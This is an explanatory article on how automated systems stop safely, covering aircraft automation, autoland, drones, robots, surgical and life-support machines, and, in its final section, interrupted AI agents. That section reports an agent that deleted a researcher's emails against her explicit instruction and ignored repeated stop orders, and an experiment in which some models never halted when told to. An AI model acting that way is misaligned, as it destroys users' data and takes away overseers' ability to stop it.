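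A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, even though by then the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) a minute. When the copilot later took the right action and lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

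The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed readings agreed again after about a minute. Until then, the crew needed to keep the aircraft level. The procedure for flying without a reliable airspeed reading is to hold a known nose angle and engine power. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither copilot called for this procedure, and that neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The BEA's records show that both had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator the previous season.

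AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which includes both the inconsistent airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs". The copilots should not take all the blame, because they had to take over from the automation at night, in cloud and with false speed readings, unlike pilots who take over from a fail-passive system with the runway in sight.

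An autopilot that held the nose angle and engine power for a minute would probably have kept this aircraft flying safely, without relying on the instrument that had failed. This is easier to say in hindsight, since the same response could be dangerous if the aircraft were really losing speed.

### The 737 MAX: a function that acted on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to help prevent stalls. If the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, a sensor gave a falsely high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB's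 *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that one was MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had also assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the crew did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it. In its safety analysis, Boeing had classed an MCAS fault as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to correct the fault quickly.

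A false alarm from MCAS was especially dangerous because the system could respond only by pushing the nose down. That can save an aircraft that is about to stall, but it can also crash one that is flying normally. If ignoring a true alarm is as harmful as responding to a false one, pushing the nose down is worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms are true.

Some invented figures show why one sensor cannot meet that standard. Suppose an aircraft comes close to a stall on one flight in a million, while its sensor falsely reports a high angle on one flight in 100,000. Only 9 per cent of alarms would then be true. If two sensors had to agree and failed independently, both would give a false reading on only one flight in 10 billion, so more than 99.9 per cent of alarms would be true.

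A similar malfunction caused a second crash five months later in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people and led to the grounding of the whole fleet, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reports that Boeing changed how the sensors feed information to the cockpit and improved its manuals and pilot training. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The original version had no second reading to compare, so it could not detect a disagreement and stay off.

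On flight 447, by contrast, the computers detected that the speed readings disagreed. Comparing sensors can prevent a wrong response, but designers still have to provide something that keeps the aircraft flying afterwards.

### Automatic landing in an emergency

An emergency autoland system lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop. The American avionics maker Garmin developed one after a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure, flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew and crashed in South Dakota. Without such a system, an aircraft with an incapacitated pilot may keep flying until its fuel runs out, according to EASA's *Emergency Autoland*.

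A pilot or passenger can start the system with a button. It can also start by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight or a long period without any input from the pilot. Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a notice from the UK regulator, explains what happens next:

1. Anyone on board has a short time to cancel, which is up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and 2 minutes after an automatic start.
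2. The system transmits an emergency code, makes radio calls and looks for a suitable airport within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) or the range of the remaining fuel, whichever is less.
3. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain is too close. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, by the US aviation regulator, explains that this gives controllers time to move other traffic.
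4. It flies to the airport, lands using satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, and brakes to a stop on the runway. On some aircraft it also shuts down the engines.

The system cannot detect other aircraft and will not abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway. Safety therefore depends on controllers and other pilots keeping traffic away from the aircraft, even after it has stopped. If the system loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns.

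An automatic landing system made its first real emergency landing in Colorado on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet (7,000 metres). The system started automatically, chose an airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely. It announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio, but both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious.

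The pilots left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped, according to the operator's statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The operator said they were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned, and also mentioned its "all-or-nothing" design. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that one pilot said by radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice replied that they would have to cancel the landing to change frequency.

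Garmin had not designed the system for this use. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that regulators had accepted a lower standard of reliability than for airliners' automatic landing systems because a flight without a working pilot has little chance of landing safely. Suppose a system lands safely 99 times out of 100. It removes nearly all of the danger if the alternative is an almost certain crash. But if two healthy pilots would land safely 9,999 times out of 10,000, leaving it on makes a crash 100 times as likely.

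These figures are invented, and the pilots in Colorado faced worse conditions than on an ordinary flight. Their decision may have been right. More than 1,700 aircraft now have the system, but one success is little evidence of its reliability. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, and the FAA was investigating it.

### Drones that lose their link

A remotely flown drone loses its pilot when the radio link fails. If nobody has programmed a response, it may fly on with no one able to correct it. Common responses are:

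- **Hover.** The drone waits for the link to return. This suits a short interruption but uses up the battery.
- **Return.** It climbs to a preset height and flies back to where it took off. The height must clear every obstacle on the way, and the drone must know its position.
- **Parachute.** It stops its motors and descends slowly, but the wind decides where it lands.
- **Deliberate termination.** It cuts its motors or otherwise forces itself down, to keep it from reaching people or other aircraft.

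Operators can combine these responses. Suppose a drone has enough charge for 18 minutes, needs 6 minutes to get home and keeps 3 minutes in reserve. It can hover for up to 9 minutes before it has to leave. If the wind doubles the time it needs to get home, it can hover for only 3 minutes. A fixed waiting time that is safe on a calm day may leave the drone without enough charge to return on a windy one. Some fixed-wing drones cannot hover, so they wait by flying in circles.

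A return programme can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from flying back as planned. It flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

Small aircraft with people on board can use parachutes too. The manufacturer Cirrus credits its whole-aircraft parachute with saving 270 lives since its first real use in 2002, according to The Air Current. Some of those pilots might have landed safely without it, but nobody knows which, and the same doubt applies to other emergency systems.

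For a drone, the choice between a parachute and a free fall depends on what is below. If the motors stop while a drone is flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres, and air resistance is negligible, it hits the ground after 4.5 seconds, about 68 metres further on, at a vertical speed of 44 metres per second. A parachute that slows its descent to 5 metres per second reduces the energy of the vertical impact by almost 99 per cent. But the descent takes 20 seconds, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries the drone 200 metres in that time.

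A parachute is better over a town, where the drone might land on someone, but a short fall into an empty field may be safer beside an airport or a busy motorway. Deliberate termination gives up the drone to protect other people, so its designers need an area below where nobody is likely to be, rather than a safe state for the drone itself.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Many humanoid and four-legged robots stay upright by constantly adjusting their joints. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft standard, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Cutting the power, the usual emergency response, creates a new danger because such a robot can fall. If a 1.7-metre humanoid toppled like a stiff pole, the top of its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres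 per second (25 kilometres per hour). A robot whose knees gave way would fall differently, but it could still injure someone next to it.

Joint brakes can hold a walking robot upright if it is already standing still with its weight above its feet, but if the joints lock in the middle of a step, the robot topples over.

To stop walking without falling, a robot may have to take another step. In a simple model, the robot's weight is concentrated at its centre of mass, which stays at height *h* and moves forward at speed *v*. The robot comes to rest if it puts a foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

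$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With its centre of mass at 0.9 metres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot has to place its foot about 45 centimetres ahead. If a person or a hole is there, it needs another way to stop. An emergency stop can therefore require the robot to move towards the person it is supposed to protect.

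Manufacturers have several ways to stop a walking robot. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot has one emergency stop that cuts motor power at once and another that makes it sit down first. In 2025, Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its humanoid Digit, which brings the robot to rest before cutting the power. Unitree's robots have a damping mode, in which the motors resist movement so that the robot sinks to the ground instead of dropping freely. A robot can also stop walking and keep its balance with the power on, but only while its battery, sensors and controller are working.

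Sitting or crouching before switching off is usually the best of these options, because it leaves the robot at rest. But it takes time and working motors, and the robot could trap someone's hand or foot as it folds. If the controller has failed, cutting the power may be the only option, and people are then safe only if the robot cannot fall on them. At its first commercial sites, Agility kept Digit in areas closed to people.

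No ISO standard for these robots is in force yet. According to the proposal for one, published by ISO, the existing rules for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and those for driverless industrial trucks exclude robots that balance actively. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, when national members were reviewing it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, which would mean publication in 2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, Germany's standards body.

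The draft covers only robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots and robots whose speed and direction a person controls. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This approach makes sense while designs differ so much, but it means each manufacturer has to show that its robot can sit, crouch or fall without hurting anyone.

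## What happens when a machine stops during surgery or life support?

A walking robot can sit down before it switches off, but a surgical robot that stops during an operation leaves a patient with open wounds. The danger to the patient depends on how far the operation has progressed.

### Why the stage of an operation matters

Surgeons can remove some kidney tumours and keep the rest of the kidney. They clamp the kidney's artery, cut out the tumour while little blood is flowing, stitch the cut and remove the clamp. At body temperature, the kidney can go without blood for only about half an hour.

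| Stage | If everyone stopped here | Shortest way to a safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Incisions made, artery untouched | Little immediate danger | Close the incisions and operate another day |
| Artery clamped, tumour uncut | The kidney begins to die | Take off the clamp, then close |
| Artery clamped, tumour partly cut out | The kidney begins to die, but would bleed heavily without the clamp | Finish cutting, stitch, then take off the clamp |
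| Cut stitched, clamp off | Little immediate danger | Close the incisions |

In the third stage, stopping or undoing the last step is worse than continuing. No single response suits all four stages, so an automatic mechanism would need to identify the stage before choosing a safe one.

Surgeons sometimes stop an operation partway on purpose. In "damage control" surgery on badly injured patients, they stop the worst bleeding, pack the abdomen with cloth, cover the open wound and send the patient to intensive care. They finish the operation a day or two later. The patient can safely wait that long because the team has prepared for the pause and people keep watching the patient.

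### What a surgical robot does after a fault

In nearly all robotic surgery today, a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments, while assistants stand beside the patient. When the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, detects a serious fault, it locks its arms and sounds an alarm. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* distinguishes recoverable faults, which show a yellow light on the arm, from non-recoverable faults, which show a red one. Staff follow on-screen instructions to continue after a recoverable fault, but have to restart the system after a non-recoverable one. If repeated restarts fail, they remove the robot and convert, finishing the operation with hand-held instruments or through a large incision.

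Locking the arms is a sensible first response because an instrument pressing on a bleeding vessel keeps pressing. Staff also need a hand tool that can force an instrument's jaws open, in case it locks while gripping healthy tissue.

*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes an experimental surgical robot that stalled for 3.7 minutes during a gallbladder operation on a live pig, until the team restarted the software.

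Removing a robot in an emergency is called emergency undocking. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 surgeons, assistants and other specialists from ten countries how to do it, and the panel agreed on 37 statements. If the team has time for an orderly removal, the main steps are:

1. The surgeon announces the undocking and names any arm that is controlling bleeding. The team repeats aloud which arm must stay.
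2. The surgeon stops operating at once, even if the bleeding is not under control.
3. Assistants straighten the other instruments, release them from the tissue and take them out before detaching the arms.
4. The arm controlling the bleeding stays until a hand-held instrument or a surgeon working through an open incision has taken over.
5. Staff wheel the robot away once all its arms are off.

The fourth step had unanimous support, and the second had the lowest agreement, at 83 per cent. The two steps are compatible because the surgeon can stop operating while still holding the vessel. If nobody can control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the team removes all the instruments immediately, and a trained assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon has scrubbed.

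The statements record expert opinion, not results in patients, and the panel did not vote on the order of the steps. About a third of the statements depend on the robot's design.

Training makes conversion to open surgery faster. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019), 21 gynaecologists responded to a simulated injury to a major blood vessel. The average time until they began open surgery fell from 139 seconds before training to 89 seconds four weeks later. If a vessel bled at half a litre a minute, the patient would lose about 1.2 litres in 139 seconds and 0.7 litres in 89, out of the roughly 5 litres in an adult's body. The participants knew that the course was about undocking quickly, and the study had no untrained comparison group. In another study, summarised in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted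 surgery*, 20 simulations cut the conversion time by 55 per cent. Doing steps in the wrong order accounted for 70 per cent of the errors.

### What the US incident reports show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of incidents involving medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used language-processing software to find and classify the database's reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the United States in that period. In 1,104 of the reported cases, the surgical team had to restart the system, switch to surgery without the robot or reschedule the operation.

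| Malfunction | Reports | Restarted | Converted | Rescheduled | Injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 43% | 62% | 25% | 4% |
| Loss or blurring of video | 275 | 19% | 53% | 34% | 7% |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.3% | 8% |
| Sparks or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 0.2% | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| Unintended instrument behaviour | 1,078 | 3% | 9% | 2% | 5% |

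A system error means that the robot's own safety mechanisms have detected a problem and stopped it. These stops interrupted many operations, but reporters linked only 24 of the 536 to an injury or death. Sparks and damaged covers rarely interrupted an operation, but reports of them were about four times as likely to involve an injured patient. This is probably because the surgical team can still act after the robot stops, whereas a spark has already burned the patient by the time anyone sees it.

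A safe fallback also helps only if the team uses it. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot went into a non-recoverable error. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of converting the procedure. The operation became very long, carbon dioxide used to keep the surgical space open leaked out, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures.

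The database does not reliably show how often these events happen. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 per cent of the reports. Based on the reports, the malfunction rate is 0.46 per cent of procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3 per cent. Robots also did not cause all the deaths. In the 86 death reports that the researchers read individually, half the reporters blamed the inherent risks of surgery and nearly a third gave no cause.

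A more recent review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls this the most comprehensive set of adverse-event data. Newer figures are narrower. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 FDA reports from 2013 to 2023, 2,084 of which involved harm, to train a text classifier, and gives no rate per operation. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports that a different robot, the Senhance, malfunctioned in 10 of 295 operations, or 3.4 per cent, close to the hospitals' earlier average. Surgeons finished all 295 operations and switched to another surgical method in only three, mostly because of difficult anatomy.

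Surgical teams may switch to open surgery even after a robot restarts. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da Vinci XI surgical system*, a nurse at a Brazilian hospital describes a power failure after which the robot came back on. The surgeon still switched to open surgery because the robot might have become unstable again.

### Machines that have to keep running

If a surgical robot stops, surgeons can continue the operation by hand if they are trained to do it without the robot. Other machines do work that nobody in the room can do unaided.

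| Machine | What stopping does | Time before serious harm | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart–lung machine | Blood stops circulating | Minutes at body temperature | A hand crank for the pump, or a new part |
| Ventilator | Breathing stops, if the patient cannot breathe unaided | Minutes | A bag that staff squeeze by hand, then another ventilator |
| Surgical robot | The instruments hold still | Seconds to hours, depending on the stage | Hand-held instruments or open surgery |
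| Insulin pump | No more insulin arrives | Hours | Insulin injections |

When a ventilator stops, the patient still has a reserve of oxygen in the lungs. An adult's lungs hold roughly 2.5 litres of gas after breathing out, and the body uses about a quarter of a litre of oxygen a minute. A patient on nearly pure oxygen may therefore have eight or nine minutes, but one on ordinary air has less than two. Lung disease shortens both times.

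During open-heart surgery, a heart–lung machine pumps the patient's blood through an oxygenator, which does the work of the lungs. *Failure to oxygenate during cardiopulmonary bypass; treatment options and intervention algorithm* reports seven suspected oxygenator problems in 15 years at Boston Children's Hospital. The staff responded differently depending on the stage:

- In two cases, the blood still carried enough oxygen and the patient was unlikely to need the machine again, so they changed nothing.
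- In two cases, they took the patient off the machine as normal and then replaced the oxygenator in case it was needed again.
- In one case, they replaced it while the surgeons had deliberately stopped the circulation and cooled the patient to 18°C.
- In one case, they replaced the whole circuit because of what looked like clots.
- In one case, the oxygenator failed after about six and a half hours, while a clamp still separated the heart from the circulation. They used a "piggyback" technique, which adds a second oxygenator to the circuit.

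Cooling slows the body's use of oxygen, so a patient can tolerate around half an hour of a stop that would normally cause brain damage within minutes. By cooling the patient beforehand, the surgeons had in effect created a temporary safe state, which gave the staff time to make the repair.

Because such failures are rare, few people have dealt with one on a real patient. Willcox (2023), in *Oxygenator failure*, writes that many perfusionists, the specialists who run these machines, have never replaced an oxygenator during an operation. *Evaluation of Knowledge, Attitudes, and Experiences of Perfusionists on the Safety* surveyed 109 perfusionists and found that 52 per cent had encountered air bubbles between the oxygenator and the filter that protects the patient, but only 67 per cent said they could deal with the problem.

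### Insulin pumps that pause

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and many wear a pump that supplies it. Too much insulin can lower a sleeping person's blood sugar enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. A pump with low-glucose suspension stops the insulin when a sensor under the skin detects low blood sugar and the wearer does not respond to an alarm. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, the pause lasts up to two hours, and then the pump returns to its programmed rate.

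Insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops, so newer pumps stop before blood sugar reaches the wearer's chosen limit. One model stops when the reading is less than 3.9 millimoles per litre above the limit and the pump predicts that it will be within 1.1 of the limit in 30 minutes. If the limit is 3.5 and blood sugar is falling by 0.05 a minute, the pump stops at 6.1, a normal level, because it predicts 4.6 half an hour later. A pump that waited for the limit would keep delivering insulin for another 52 minutes.

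Researchers have tested these pauses unusually well. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes* identifies ten randomised trials and one other study, with 1,130 participants in total. The studies lasted from two weeks to 12 months. Device makers paid for five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more.

The ASPIRE In-Home trial, published in 2013, gave 247 people an insulin pump and a glucose sensor but switched on automatic suspension for only half of them. Over three months, the group with suspension had 1.5 episodes of low blood sugar a week at night, compared with 2.2 in the other group. Four people without suspension had a severe episode and nobody with it did, and average blood sugar did not rise. Since both groups had sensors and alarms, the difference is good evidence that the stop itself helps.

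The SMILE trial tested predictive suspension in 153 people at high risk. There were three severe episodes with suspension and 18 without it. But the comparison group had no continuous sensor, so some of the benefit may have come from the sensor rather than the suspension. *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* (Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) later analysed the same group further.

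The pause cannot last indefinitely, because a person with no insulin begins to break down fat into acids called ketones, which can reach dangerous levels within hours. A faulty sensor can also stop the insulin of someone whose blood sugar is already high. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* raises this concern, but reports only mildly raised blood sugar and very few ketones after temporary pauses. The automatic restart after two hours protects the wearer by limiting the harm from a false alarm, even if they sleep through it.

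### Essential performance and the single-fault rule

IEC 60601-1, the international safety standard for electrical medical equipment, addresses these differences through "essential performance", meaning any clinical function whose loss, or decline beyond limits the manufacturer sets, would create an unacceptable risk. Delivering breaths is essential performance for a ventilator in intensive care. For an insulin pump, a two-hour pause can be acceptable, but an unnoticed failure lasting all night is not.

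The standard also requires equipment to remain free of unacceptable risk when any one protective measure fails or any one abnormal condition occurs. If one fault causes another, the two count as a single fault. A power surge that destroyed both a pump's main controller and its backup would be one fault, and the design would have to cope with it. The design need not cope with two independent faults together if someone will detect the first before the second occurs, or if the second is extremely unlikely.

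Neither rule requires every machine to be fail-operational. The standard for intensive-care ventilators, ISO 80601-2-12, lets a ventilator raise an alarm instead of continuing to ventilate within the set limits. That is reasonable in a ward where a nurse can start ventilating the patient with a hand-squeezed bag within seconds, but an alarm would be of little use to a patient alone at home.

### Robots that operate by themselves

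In experimental autonomous surgery, software moves the instruments and a surgeon supervises. The best-known example comes from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that was tested on eight gallbladders from dead pigs and clipped and cut the bile duct and artery on all eight without human intervention. This is only one phase of gallbladder removal, although Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025) reported that the robot had removed the gallbladders.

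Every three seconds, the system's planner uses recent camera images to determine the next step and whether the robot has made an error. If it finds one, it sends a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me" to a second program, which moves the arms. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show a clip applier aimed at both tubes instead of one, another that overshot its target and a gripper that missed the gallbladder. The robot corrected each error and continued. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per procedure.

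Self-correction works well for errors like these because the robot can try again, but cutting an artery before clipping it would be irreversible. Courthouse News reports that the robot sometimes proposed to do this during training and the researchers had to correct it. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, reports that the planner chose the right correction 70 per cent of the time in the tests.

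The fallback was a surgeon who could stop the robot and finish by hand. Axel Krieger, who led the research, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot slowly so that people could intervene. Nobody had to, so the experiment did not test the fallback. Eight successes are also weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that failed on 31 per cent of gallbladders would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing eight in a row. The experiment also used dead tissue, which does not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

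Software has since cut living tissue. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on recordings of a surgeon removing rabbits' appendixes, then tested it on four live rabbits. It completed the operation in three of them, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. The robot cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue by passing a high-frequency current through it. Current could flow only if five conditions held, including that the jaws were closed and the operator had not locked the instrument. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

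The robot's software could not reliably identify the stage of the operation. It matched the surgeon's assessment on only 24.6 per cent of control steps, so the surgeon pressed a key to indicate each stage. Without that input, an automatic mechanism could not reliably select a safe way to stop.

In the fourth rabbit, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot as the surgeon handed control to the software, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. This was a good moment to stop, because the software had not yet touched any tissue. The robot would also have stopped if an instrument had strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point in the abdomen, but under software control none strayed more than 0.84 millimetres. So no automatic stop occurred during a cut, when stopping would have been most dangerous.

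## What is left behind when an AI agent is stopped partway through a task?

When a surgical robot stops, the team can see what it has left unfinished. But an AI agent does much of its work on other organisations' computers, so its unfinished work may be spread across several companies.

In a hypothetical example, an agent arranges a business trip in four steps. It books a flight for $400, a hotel for $300 and a car for $150, each from a different company, and then emails a client to confirm the visit. Cancelling the flight costs $100, while the hotel and car are free to cancel. A language model chooses each step, and an ordinary program, often called a harness, sends the requests and passes the replies back to the model.

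### Four meanings of "stop"

Someone who stops this agent may be doing any of four things.

| Action | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | Its decisions and new requests | Bookings, and requests that companies have already received |
| Withdraw its credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Its access to the companies' systems | Bookings, and a program that is still running |
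| Cancel calls in progress | Work that a company has not finished, if the company cooperates | Everything the company has already done |
| Reverse its effects | The bookings, as far as the companies allow | Fees, and messages that people have read |

The first three leave the world as the agent left it. Only the fourth changes what has already happened, and it requires new actions.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) distinguishes two ways of stopping an agent. A user may want to halt one category of actions, for example by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials, or to shut the agent down altogether. Withdrawing credentials can also make it harder to clean up. If only the agent had access to the airline's booking system, nobody else can use that system to cancel the flight.

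Cancelling a call between programs may not stop the work, and it does not undo what has already been done. gRPC's *Cancellation*, a guide to a widely used system for such calls, explains that a program cancels to signal that it no longer needs the result. The receiving server should then stop working, but if it has already booked a hotel room, for example, the room stays booked. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, warns that a cancellation may arrive after the work is complete. It lets servers ignore the notice if they cannot cancel the request. It also advises the program that cancelled to ignore any late reply, such as the hotel's booking confirmation.

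When a user cancels a task, the company running the language model notices the closed connection within a few hundred milliseconds and stops generating text, according to tianpan.co's *The Downstream API That Kept Writing After the User Cancelled the Conversation* (2026). But a service that takes payments or stores records may keep running, depending on how its engineers built it. A user who sees the text stop may therefore wrongly assume that everything else has stopped too.

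Servers that run agents have the same problem. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a server aborts a run because the user has changed the instructions, leftover output and work from that run can still affect the application. Their system revokes the old run's permission to publish anything before reclaiming its resources.

### Telling an agent to stop

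Many users will first tell the agent to stop, which works only if the agent obeys. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to a large email inbox and told it to suggest emails to delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway and ignored Yue's repeated commands by phone to stop, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. OpenClaw operates on the user's own computer, and Yue had to run to that computer, a Mac mini, to stop the agent.

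TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue suspects that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its history to save space, and that this removed the instruction to wait. A safety rule can be lost this way if it exists only in the agent's history.

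One experiment suggests that whether an agent obeys an order to stop depends heavily on the model. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine health check to run on a server and told them to halt after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 runs. In the 20 runs where the order appeared in a command's output, they never mentioned it. In the 20 where it arrived as a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but still finished the check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the order in the command output.

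Munirathinam also built a harness that ended the agent's loop as soon as the stop order appeared. In a separate test with simulated tools, it stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the agents had to stop themselves. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the harness does not rely on the model to comply. Because the tools were simulated, the test could not show what damage a sudden stop might leave behind. With the travel agent, the same harness would prevent the next booking but would not cancel the one already made.

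### What remains after each step

| When the stop comes | What exists | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Flight requested, no reply yet | Perhaps a flight | Ask the airline |
| Flight confirmed | A flight, but nowhere to stay | Book the rest, or cancel for $100 |
| Hotel requested, no reply yet | A flight and perhaps a hotel | Ask the hotel, then decide |
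| Hotel confirmed | A flight and a hotel, but no car | Book the car, or cancel both for $100 |
| Car requested, no reply yet | A flight, a hotel and perhaps a car | Ask the car company, then decide |
| Car confirmed | A complete trip that the client has not heard about | Send the email |
| Email submitted, no reply yet | A complete trip, and a client who may have heard | Check whether the email went out |
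| Email sent | A complete trip and an informed client | Nothing |

As in the kidney operation, the right response depends on the stage, but it also depends on why the agent stopped. If its computer crashed after it booked the hotel, the traveller probably wants someone to book the car. If the user stopped it because it had chosen the wrong city, booking a car there would make things worse.

The hardest cases arise when a company has acted but the agent has not heard back. Akka's *What happens when an agent fails mid-task?*, a guide by a company that sells software for this problem, explains that an agent restarting without a record of the outcome cannot tell whether a call succeeded or never happened. If it repeats the request, the traveller may get two rooms, and if it doesn't, the traveller may have none. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* raises the possibility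 that a user who sees a trip booking fail will also try again and book every part of it twice.

Suppose the agent takes 20 seconds to choose each of its four steps and waits 2 seconds for each reply, 88 seconds in all. A stop at a random moment would have about a 9 per cent chance of coming while the agent was waiting for a reply. Only a stop in the first 20 seconds, 23 per cent of the total, is certain to leave nothing behind. An agent that requested the flight, hotel and car at the same time would finish sooner, but a stop before any of them replied could leave any of eight combinations of bookings.

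### Transactions and logs

Database engineers have dealt with interrupted tasks for decades. Their basic tool is the atomic transaction, a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. If one company sold the flight, the room and the car from a single database, the agent could request all three as one transaction. A crash halfway through would then leave none of them booked.

Databases commonly achieve this with a write-ahead log. Before changing any data, the database writes the old and new values to permanent storage, for example that seat 14C will change from free to booked. Once the log contains all the changes, the database adds an entry marking the transaction as committed. After a crash, it reads the log, completes the committed transactions and uses the old values to undo the others.

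Stopping at any point in this procedure does no lasting harm, because the log always contains enough information to finish the changes or undo them. This works only because the database controls all the data and can hide unfinished changes from everyone else. The database cannot take back an email that has already been sent.

An agent can keep a similar log. *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, recommends recording every operation before carrying it out, so that someone can undo it or at least reconstruct what happened. The travel agent would make one entry before requesting a room and a second when the hotel replied. If the second is missing, the agent still does not know whether it has a room.

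One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent attaches to each request. If the hotel's booking system supports these keys, the agent can safely repeat a request with the same number, because the system will return the original result instead of booking a second room.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit extends the all-or-nothing rule to several databases. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe a version in which a coordinator collects promises from all the participants before any of them makes a final change. For the trip, it would work like this:

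1. The airline sets a seat aside, records this in permanent storage and tells the coordinator that it is prepared.
2. The coordinator asks the hotel and the car company to prepare, and each replies when it has done so.
3. Once all three are prepared, the coordinator records its decision to commit and informs them.
4. Each company makes its booking final.

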